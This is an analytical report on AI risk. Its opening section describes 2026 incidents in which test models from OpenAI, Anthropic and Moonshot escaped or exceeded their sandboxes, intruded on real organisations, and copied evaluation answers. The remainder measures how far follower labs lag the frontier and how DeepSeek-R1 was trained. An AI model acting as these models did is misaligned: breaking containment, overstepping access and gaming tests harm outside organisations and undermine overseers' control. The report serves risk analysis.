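In July and August 2026, developers and outside testers reported a series of cases in which AI models acted outside their test environments. These cases involve loss of control on a small scale and are the best evidence so far of danger that arises when a capability first appears.

The most serious incident was the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were supposed to solve hard security exercises in isolation, and they broke out largely to find the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises the models discussed among themselves were from those 198.

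OpenAI ran these tests without the full safeguards of its public products. In a later experiment, adding the public product's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. One team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the company did not discover the intrusion until an alert on 19 July. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), several safety experts said the models appeared to have reached the level OpenAI's own policy called "critical", at which it had promised to pause development. OpenAI paused some training afterwards.

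OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That interpretation serves its interests, though its models did enter through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's broke out. OpenAI later reported a similar incident at the same outside testing company, Irregular, and ABC News'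 *'A concern to all'* (2026) counts Meta among the companies that disclosed autonomous hacks.

Then a follower's model did something similar. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By 7 August, the security firm Frontier Security had reported that K3 had left its test environment, found the answers on a public website and copied them, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, attributes the escape to loopholes in that environment. K3 didn't attack anyone, but it didn't need to, because the answers were freely available. Researchers told Wired that K3 is widely available and has fewer guardrails than the leaders' models, according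 to Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026).

The incidents confirm that leading developers can't prevent harm during testing by restricting release. Anthropic's newest model, like the one mainly responsible at OpenAI, was for internal use only. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that the EU AI Act may still apply to models they keep in-house.

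The K3 case suggests that the tendency to leave a test environment and look up the answers is not confined to the frontier. It does not establish whether K3 could have done serious damage. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to match the capabilities of its own models soon. The followers will then have a warning that OpenAI lacked, though it will help only if they read the reports and act on them. But they will have fewer remedies if their models are open-weight. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, while Moonshot could not quarantine copies that other people had downloaded.

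The public record is probably incomplete. Anthropic found its cases only because it looked, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A developer that reports no incidents may not have checked for any.

### Classifying a danger

The following steps sort a danger into one or more of the patterns.

1. Describe one specific harm, including who or what would cause it. "Cyber risk" is too broad.
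2. Imagine that the model in question stays as it is while everyone else's models improve for two years. If the harm remains about as likely and as severe, the danger is fixed-threshold.
3. If the harm shrinks, name the people and systems that would prevent it and check that they will be in place. If they will, the danger is relative. Otherwise, treat it as fixed-threshold for now.
4. Ask whether the harm could happen while a developer trains or tests the model. If so, it is also a first-arrival danger, and the leaders' internal precautions matter whatever the earlier answers were.

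The danger that a small group will use a model to help make a dangerous virus is a fixed-threshold danger, meaning that it comes from every model above a certain level of capability. Two years of progress elsewhere would not make the virus safer unless someone had used the time to prepare vaccines or screen DNA orders. The harm also requires people with a laboratory, so it is unlikely to happen during training. This classification would be wrong if laboratory skill or materials were the real obstacle. In that case, groups with much better models would have no more success in the laboratory.

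A criminal might use an open-weight model to attack browsers whose users have not yet installed a security fix. This danger is partly relative, because defenders may find flaws sooner and deliver fixes faster as other models improve. For hospitals or small firms that rarely update their software, the danger remains fixed-threshold. It would be wrong to call the danger relative for anyone if models well behind the frontier kept breaking into promptly updated systems. If old models stopped succeeding even against neglected systems, the fixed-threshold label would be too pessimistic.

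In the misalignment case, a system escapes from its developer and tries to gain power. This could happen during training or testing, so the leading developers face it first, which makes it a first-arrival danger. The danger is also relative if stronger, trustworthy systems would be searching for the escaped one, but nobody has shown that they would find it. Calling it relative would look wrong if a lagging system stayed at large for weeks while better ones searched for it, or if the better ones turned out to share its aims.

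When the evidence is unclear, the two possible mistakes have different consequences. Mistaking a relative danger for a fixed-threshold one leads to unnecessary restrictions on small models, and Puri's comparison suggests that much of the burden would fall on legitimate users. If a fixed-threshold danger is treated as relative, the followers are ignored until one of them has the capability, which may be too late. For harms on the scale of a pandemic, it is safer to assume a fixed threshold until there is good evidence against one.

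## Measuring how far followers are behind

Some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability. How long a leader's caution protects people from them depends on the capability lag, which is the time followers take to match the leader. Published estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers tested and how they measured the lag, so an estimate is of little use without its method.

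### From test scores to months

Researchers usually calculate a lag in five steps.

1. Choose a capability and a way to measure it, such as a set of hacking tasks or an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).
2. Choose a level of performance, usually the score of the best follower's model.
3. Find the first closed model that reached this level, and note its release date.
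4. Find the first follower's model that reached it, and note that date too.
5. Subtract the first date from the second.

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag of 3.4 months, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first closed model to score that high. The best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind the frontier.

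The lag in months is more useful for a fixed-threshold danger because it measures how long the leaders had a given ability before a follower did. The gap in points measures how much better the best model is on a given day. That matters more for a relative danger, although nobody knows how many points ahead a system would need to be to contain a weaker one.

A lag also describes a gap that has already closed. GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months, but a follower could take more or less time to match Claude Fable 5. Using a past lag as a forecast assumes that followers will keep up with the frontier as well as they did before.

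### Overall capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or around 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

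For each day in the 2026 calculation, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is lenient toward followers. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

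The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points should correspond to a lag of about seven months, rather than the four months found under the lenient rule. Most of the difference comes from that rule, which shortens the lag in months but does not affect the gap in points. Under the strict rule, the lag is six months.

The remaining difference is unsurprising, because the frontier advances in jumps. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier to 153.5 that November. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. By the five steps above, it was five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro was the first frontier model to reach its level. Measured from the release of GPT-5, the frontier model it had overtaken, the gap was eight months.

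Models' scores can shift when Epoch AI updates the index. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data, while GPT-5 scored 150 in both. The increase in the gap from 7 to 8 points is therefore weak evidence that followers fell further behind.

The choice of index can matter even more. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, but Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro had already overtaken it on Artificial Analysis's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Someone looking only at the second index would conclude that a follower had caught up with OpenAI's flagship.

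### Hacking skills

Followers' lag in a dangerous skill is more informative about misuse risk than their lag in general ability. The best measurements are in cybersecurity.

On a separate version of Epoch AI's index, the top open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. That was above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below GPT-5.5 from April (162), as Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. This comparison is the basis for the lag of six to seven months that Barry reported. By October, the frontier had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

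The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs its own tests, put the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The July comparison used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a software flaw or working out how a program functions. Eighteen suited a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out 4.3 months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like a closed model five months older.

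AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI system has to attack from start to finish on its own. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

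GLM-5.2, released in mid-June 2026, therefore has several lags. The table also includes an overall assessment by the American standards agency NIST, which placed the model level with GPT-5.2.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Release of the closed model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis's index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
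| NIST's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | about 6 months |
| AISI's long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | almost 7 months |

Because AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. The testers also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. The distinction matters to defenders because a skilled criminal who plans the attack and uses the model for individual steps may need only the narrow skills, which arrived after four months. A novice who wants the model to do everything would have had to wait longer.

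The followers' models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Average scores can hide the outcome that matters most. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. It completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reported. Those averages suggest steady catching up, but on a separate test of attacks on software flaws, Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to achieve the most severe result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models succeeded in an average of 20 of 41, according to NIST. Kimi K3 had therefore not yet reached the threshold for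 a danger that depends on that result.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better in AISI's next comparison, in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same tools and that the testers had switched off Claude Mythos 5's safeguards. The comparison therefore measured the models' ability rather than their willingness to help.

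The lag in this case was between four and five months. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in late October and published the weights in November, so using either date gives a similar lag. The choice of date could matter a great deal for other models, because a developer can sell access for months before publishing the weights. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed roughly the same since July, while the hacking ability of openly available models has risen.

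### Followers that keep their models closed

Most published estimates concern open-weight models. For loss of control, a follower that keeps its weights private counts just as much.

Some of these followers are much closer to the frontier than the open-weight averages suggest. In April 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's general index, just below the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, while the two leaders scored 169. At the index's long-run pace, a three-point gain takes about two and a half months. Google had been further behind for much of the year, so a company can go from follower to leading developer within months.

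Closed models are not always near the frontier, however. The preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 in April 2026, slightly less than the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which came out the same day. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order could easily be reversed.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Estimates of the trend differ. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills shrank between 2025 and July 2026 and then held steady. yaroslavvb found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's index peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. In a comparison of 17 separate benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1, and has risen since.

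Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of time periods. Epoch AI's first average covers nearly three years and its second only five months, so the increase could be an ordinary fluctuation. A single release can also change the lag by months. There isn't yet a good reason to extend any of these trends into 2027, so a plan that works only if the lag grows would be risky.

### Errors and their direction

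Some errors make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, the most important being tuning to benchmarks. A developer can train its model, on purpose or by accident, on questions like those in a well-known test, which raises the model's score more than its ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, perhaps because the developers of these models optimise harder for public ones.

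The comparison of 17 benchmarks gives an idea of the size of this effect. It sets score levels for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months from the first closed model to pass each level to the first open-weight model to pass it. The recent lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and set-up mistakes can lower the scores. Leading developers have also had some exposure to the questions in a few supposedly private tests, which could have helped their models pass a level early. Even so, tuning could plausibly explain much of the difference, and followers may be even further behind on everyday work that resembles no benchmark.

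Other errors make followers look further behind than they are. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance through better instructions, tools or settings. AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A criminal group with one downloaded model and plenty of time may get more out of it than AISI did.

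A follower can also publish a weaker model than it is able to build. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that skill before publishing the weights. The published model's score is therefore a poor guide to what Moonshot, or a less careful developer using the same methods, could build.

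Unreleased models hide part of the leaders' advantage. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower releases an equally good one in August. The public lag is four months, but by August the leader has had its model for seven. If the follower finished its own model in July, the lag between completion dates was six months. Axios's reporting on Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the hidden part could be large, though followers have unreleased models too.

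Right after a sudden jump at the frontier, the latest lag may be far too short as a forecast. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking skills, according to Epoch AI. On the day of such a jump, the gap in points widens, but the lag in months stays the same because the best follower still matches the same old model. The lag then grows by a day every day until a follower catches up.

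AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's advances. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 within the usual lag, at least on three ranges. The frontier has since advanced sharply again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November, above the earlier trend, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. No one yet knows how long followers will take to match it.

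### Which figure to use

A hospital or software company preparing for attacks with downloaded models should plan on having four months after the release of a closed model with the relevant skill. This is the low end of AISI's range, which is appropriate because finishing the defences early does much less harm than finishing them late. The higher figure of six or seven months is reasonable only for attacks in which the model has to work through a whole network alone. If the leader gives the model to vetted defenders first, those defenders can start preparing then and gain some time.

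Epoch AI's strict figure of six months is the better measure of how long a follower takes to equal a leader in general ability. The looser four-month figure measures how long it takes before the two are hard to tell apart. The eight-to-ten-month estimate from private benchmarks deserves more weight when performance on unfamiliar work matters, as it would for a government estimating when a rival could use AI to speed up its own research.

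For loss of control, the relevant lag is shorter, because the next developer to build a comparable system may well be another large company with a closed model. Meta's and Google's scores suggest a gap of two or three months between public models. A leader estimating how long it could pause before someone else builds the same system should start from that gap rather than the open-weight average. It can add the time it has already had the system internally, but its rivals may also have systems they haven't released.

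None of these estimates directly measures the lag for biological weapons. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The overall indices are a rough substitute at best, since they mostly reflect skills such as mathematics and coding. Until someone publishes a comparable series for biology, a health authority would be wise to assume a lag of only a few months.

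## What DeepSeek-R1 showed about how long leads last

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. OpenAI had announced o1 only four months earlier. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell by about 17%, a reaction that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek published its method along with the weights, so R1 is an unusually well-documented case of a follower catching up.

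### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Before answering a question, o1 writes a long chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on average on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to answer.

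The announcement did not explain how to build the model. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users only a summary, though it still charged them for the hidden text, as Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. For safety, OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to be acceptable. It also openly cited competitive advantage.

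OpenAI could not sell o1 without revealing to competitors that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning. Many of them were already exploring similar methods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on improving answers by using more compute on each one.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its size as 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). This makes V3 much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

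Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they then gave the base model tens of thousands of problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. For programming problems, the computer ran the model's code against a set of tests. They did not show the model how to reason. They also avoided using another AI model to grade this work, because a model in training can learn to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking.

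The rewards then went into a procedure called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Two other terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much at once. If the four answers are all correct or all wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

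A base model that never finds a correct answer therefore cannot improve this way. DeepSeek first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful gains on the AIME, while larger models improved substantially.

The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well each answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and compute. In a small test, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO was probably not essential.

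The result of this stage was a model called R1-Zero, whose AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had become much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on thousands of readable solutions, which people and V3 had rewritten from R1-Zero's correct answers.
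2. Repeat the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Have the resulting model answer many questions, keep the correct answers, and fine-tune on about 600,000 of these plus 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. Run a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewards helpful and harmless answers.

The extra stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, it scored 88% compared with R1-Zero's 25%.

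| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (practical coding) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek had reproduced o1's abilities where answers are easy to check, but R1 knew far fewer facts.

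DeepSeek also used about 800,000 of the training examples it had prepared for R1 to fine-tune six smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME. A base model of the same size reached only 47.0% after DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. At least at that size, copying a strong model's reasoning worked much better than developing it through reinforcement learning. The copying relied on full chains of thought, which OpenAI had hidden for its own models.

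### What the published costs leave out

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. The cost figures are chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3, the base model | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
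| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The widely quoted figure of $294,000 covers only the last three stages. Even the total leaves out salaries, chip purchases and the research behind V3. It also omits R1's failed experiments, such as grading each step of the reasoning and searching through possible solutions as game-playing programs do. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, or about 170 times the published total.

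How much a follower has to spend depends on what it wants to do. A company that wants to keep up year after year needs something like the billion dollars. A skilled team that only wanted to add reasoning to an existing model could download V3 and do it for a few hundred thousand dollars. Once DeepSeek had published R1, a user who just wanted a model that could reason didn't have to train anything.

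### Whether secrecy failed

DeepSeek reproduced o1's main advance within months, despite OpenAI's secrecy. It denies training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, an accusation that *Tracing how know-how leaves the leading labs* examines. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the *Nature* paper on R1, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other labs' replications suggest the recipe works without such copying. If so, a lab could catch up without o1's hidden chains of thought, even if they would have helped.

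DeepSeek's openness then made things easier for other developers, since a leader's method stops being secret once one capable follower rediscovers and publishes it. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that the company had "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, and the AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that it might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

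### Whether R1 was unusually cheap

Amodei argued that V3's cost was in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. The American models that V3 approached were up to a year old, so an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat weaker, which he estimated should halve the cost again. On that trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models. Eight times V3's published cost is about $45 million, which is consistent with his statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

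Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but his view has independent support. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that a model of V3's size would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Outsiders cannot verify how much text DeepSeek used, so the match shows only that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another.

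Other comparisons make V3 look more remarkable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.8 million GPU hours to train on better chips and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The difference in training time may reflect Meta's inefficiency as much as DeepSeek's breakthrough.

DeepSeek's later behaviour fits Amodei's claim that developers put their savings into stronger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with V3's 37 billion and 14.8 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens, so V4-Pro took about three times as much as V3.

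### Whether the lag grew after R1

Amodei also predicted that copying would get harder. Everyone was still spending little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a developer with a strong base model could make large gains for perhaps $1 million. Once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions, followers with fewer chips would struggle to keep up.

R1 itself gave some support to the idea that the first gains are the easiest. Checking a large software repair takes much longer than checking a numerical answer, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of such repairs, only seven points more than V3.

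DeepSeek also blamed a shortage of compute for some of its remaining lag. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower knowledge to its being trained with less compute than the leading closed models. DeepSeek's chief executive had earlier said that the company's problem was bans on chips, not money.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was also trained with GRPO but still lagged behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning was three to six months behind. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, estimated that its overall ability was about eight months behind, using some tests that were not public. V4-Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a set of competition mathematics problems but lost by 44% to 60% on a private software test. Like R1, it did best on short problems with checkable answers.

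Studies of the trend appear to contradict each other. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around R1's release, then grew to four to six months on public tests and longer on private ones. Cloutier and colleagues instead conclude that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI, measured by how long they take to match the era's first leading model. By their composite score, R1 was still well behind o1, and only DeepSeek's May 2025 update closed the gap, after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

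The two studies nearly agree about the lag in 2026, at least on public tests. They disagree mainly about whether R1 had really caught up in January 2025. The lag has since grown a little from about four months if R1 had caught up, or shrunk from over eight months if it hadn't. The claim that the lag halves from one era to the next is weak either way, since it rests on three eras and a drop from 8.5 months to six is well short of half.

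Amodei was therefore right that R1 did not make leads disappear, but his stronger prediction has not come true so far. He expected several companies to be able to produce good reasoning models only briefly. Nearly two years later, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing such models within months of the frontier. Chip limits may have slowed these companies, but we cannot tell by how much from the lags alone.

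### Which leads are likely to be as short

R1 is famous because DeepSeek caught up so quickly, so four months is not a reliable guide to how long leads usually last. The circumstances also favoured a follower. OpenAI had announced that the approach worked, DeepSeek already had a strong base model, a computer could check the answers, and the extra training was cheap. A lead should last longer where some of these conditions are missing.

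Among types of misuse, hacking resembles the R1 case because a computer can test whether an attack works. Laboratory biology is different because each test may take days and require equipment. A follower could still train a model on written biology questions, as DeepSeek did, but that would not directly teach the model which procedures work in practice.

The case is relevant to loss of control because it shows how quickly a training method and its flaws can spread. When DeepSeek used an AI grader to reward helpfulness, the rewards rose while the model's programming results fell. Developers who copy the method can run into the same problem and may miss it if they look only at the reward.

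A leader that wanted to keep such a method secret for longer would have to hide its results as well as how it works. The leader would lose sales, and the public would have less warning of what followers will soon be able to do. Even this secrecy might fail if rivals are already pursuing the same idea.

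## Estimating how many organisations will be able to build it

The chance that somebody causes a catastrophe depends on how many developers have the dangerous capability, which is the n in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. People who estimate n often count different things. Some count the organisations that can train a model at the current frontier, of which there are probably fewer than ten. Others count those that can train a model as good as the frontier was at a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, and this number grows every year. The largest count includes everyone who can run or alter a model that somebody else has published.

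The number of frontier developers matters most for a relative danger, while the two larger counts matter for a fixed-threshold danger, such as help with a pathogen.

### The falling cost of a past capability

Training a model to a given performance gets cheaper for two reasons. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed. The two gains multiply:

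cost after t years = starting cost / (hardware gain × algorithmic gain)^t

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and the combined gain is fourfold a year, the rate Amodei estimated. The cost falls to $25 million after one year, $6.25 million after two and about $1.6 million after three.

Older cases fit this rate fairly well. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

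Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). That figure uses purchase prices, so a developer that rents its chips may see no gain for a while. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, had risen 40% by spring 2026 as demand surged.

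The algorithmic gain is much less certain. The best-known estimate, from data for 2012 to 2023, is threefold a year, but it covers only pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes post-training and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts twentyfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The table applies several of these rates to the $100 million model, with a hardware gain of 1.49.

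| Algorithmic gain per year | Origin of the figure | Cost after three years | Time until the cost is $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | $3.8 million | 4.2 years |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | $1.1 million | 3.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | $30,000 | 1.7 years |
| 20× | MIRI's forecast | $3,800 | 1.4 years |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | $240 | 1.1 years |

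The costs in the lower rows are not believable. They are calculated by extending a rate estimated from a few years of data until the training run is many thousands of times smaller, but very small models cannot hold everything a large one has learned. Of the models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be replicated for single-digit millions in 2026. That is roughly a tenfold fall in three years, which is slower than even the rate in the top row.

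The last column is more useful because the times differ only by a factor of four, while the costs differ by a factor of about 16,000. At the slower rate that *Sovereign by necessity?* implies, the cost would take about six years to fall to $1 million. A planner can reasonably expect a capability that takes $100 million today to be achievable with a $1 million training run in one to six years.

### Why the published rates disagree

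Some estimates disagree because they measure different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know that the goal is attainable. The cost model above requires the catch-up rate, while the frontier rate is used to forecast what the leaders will build.

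To measure catch-up, MIRI took several score levels on Artificial Analysis's index. For each level, it found every model that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute required fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by a weighted average of nearly 60-fold.

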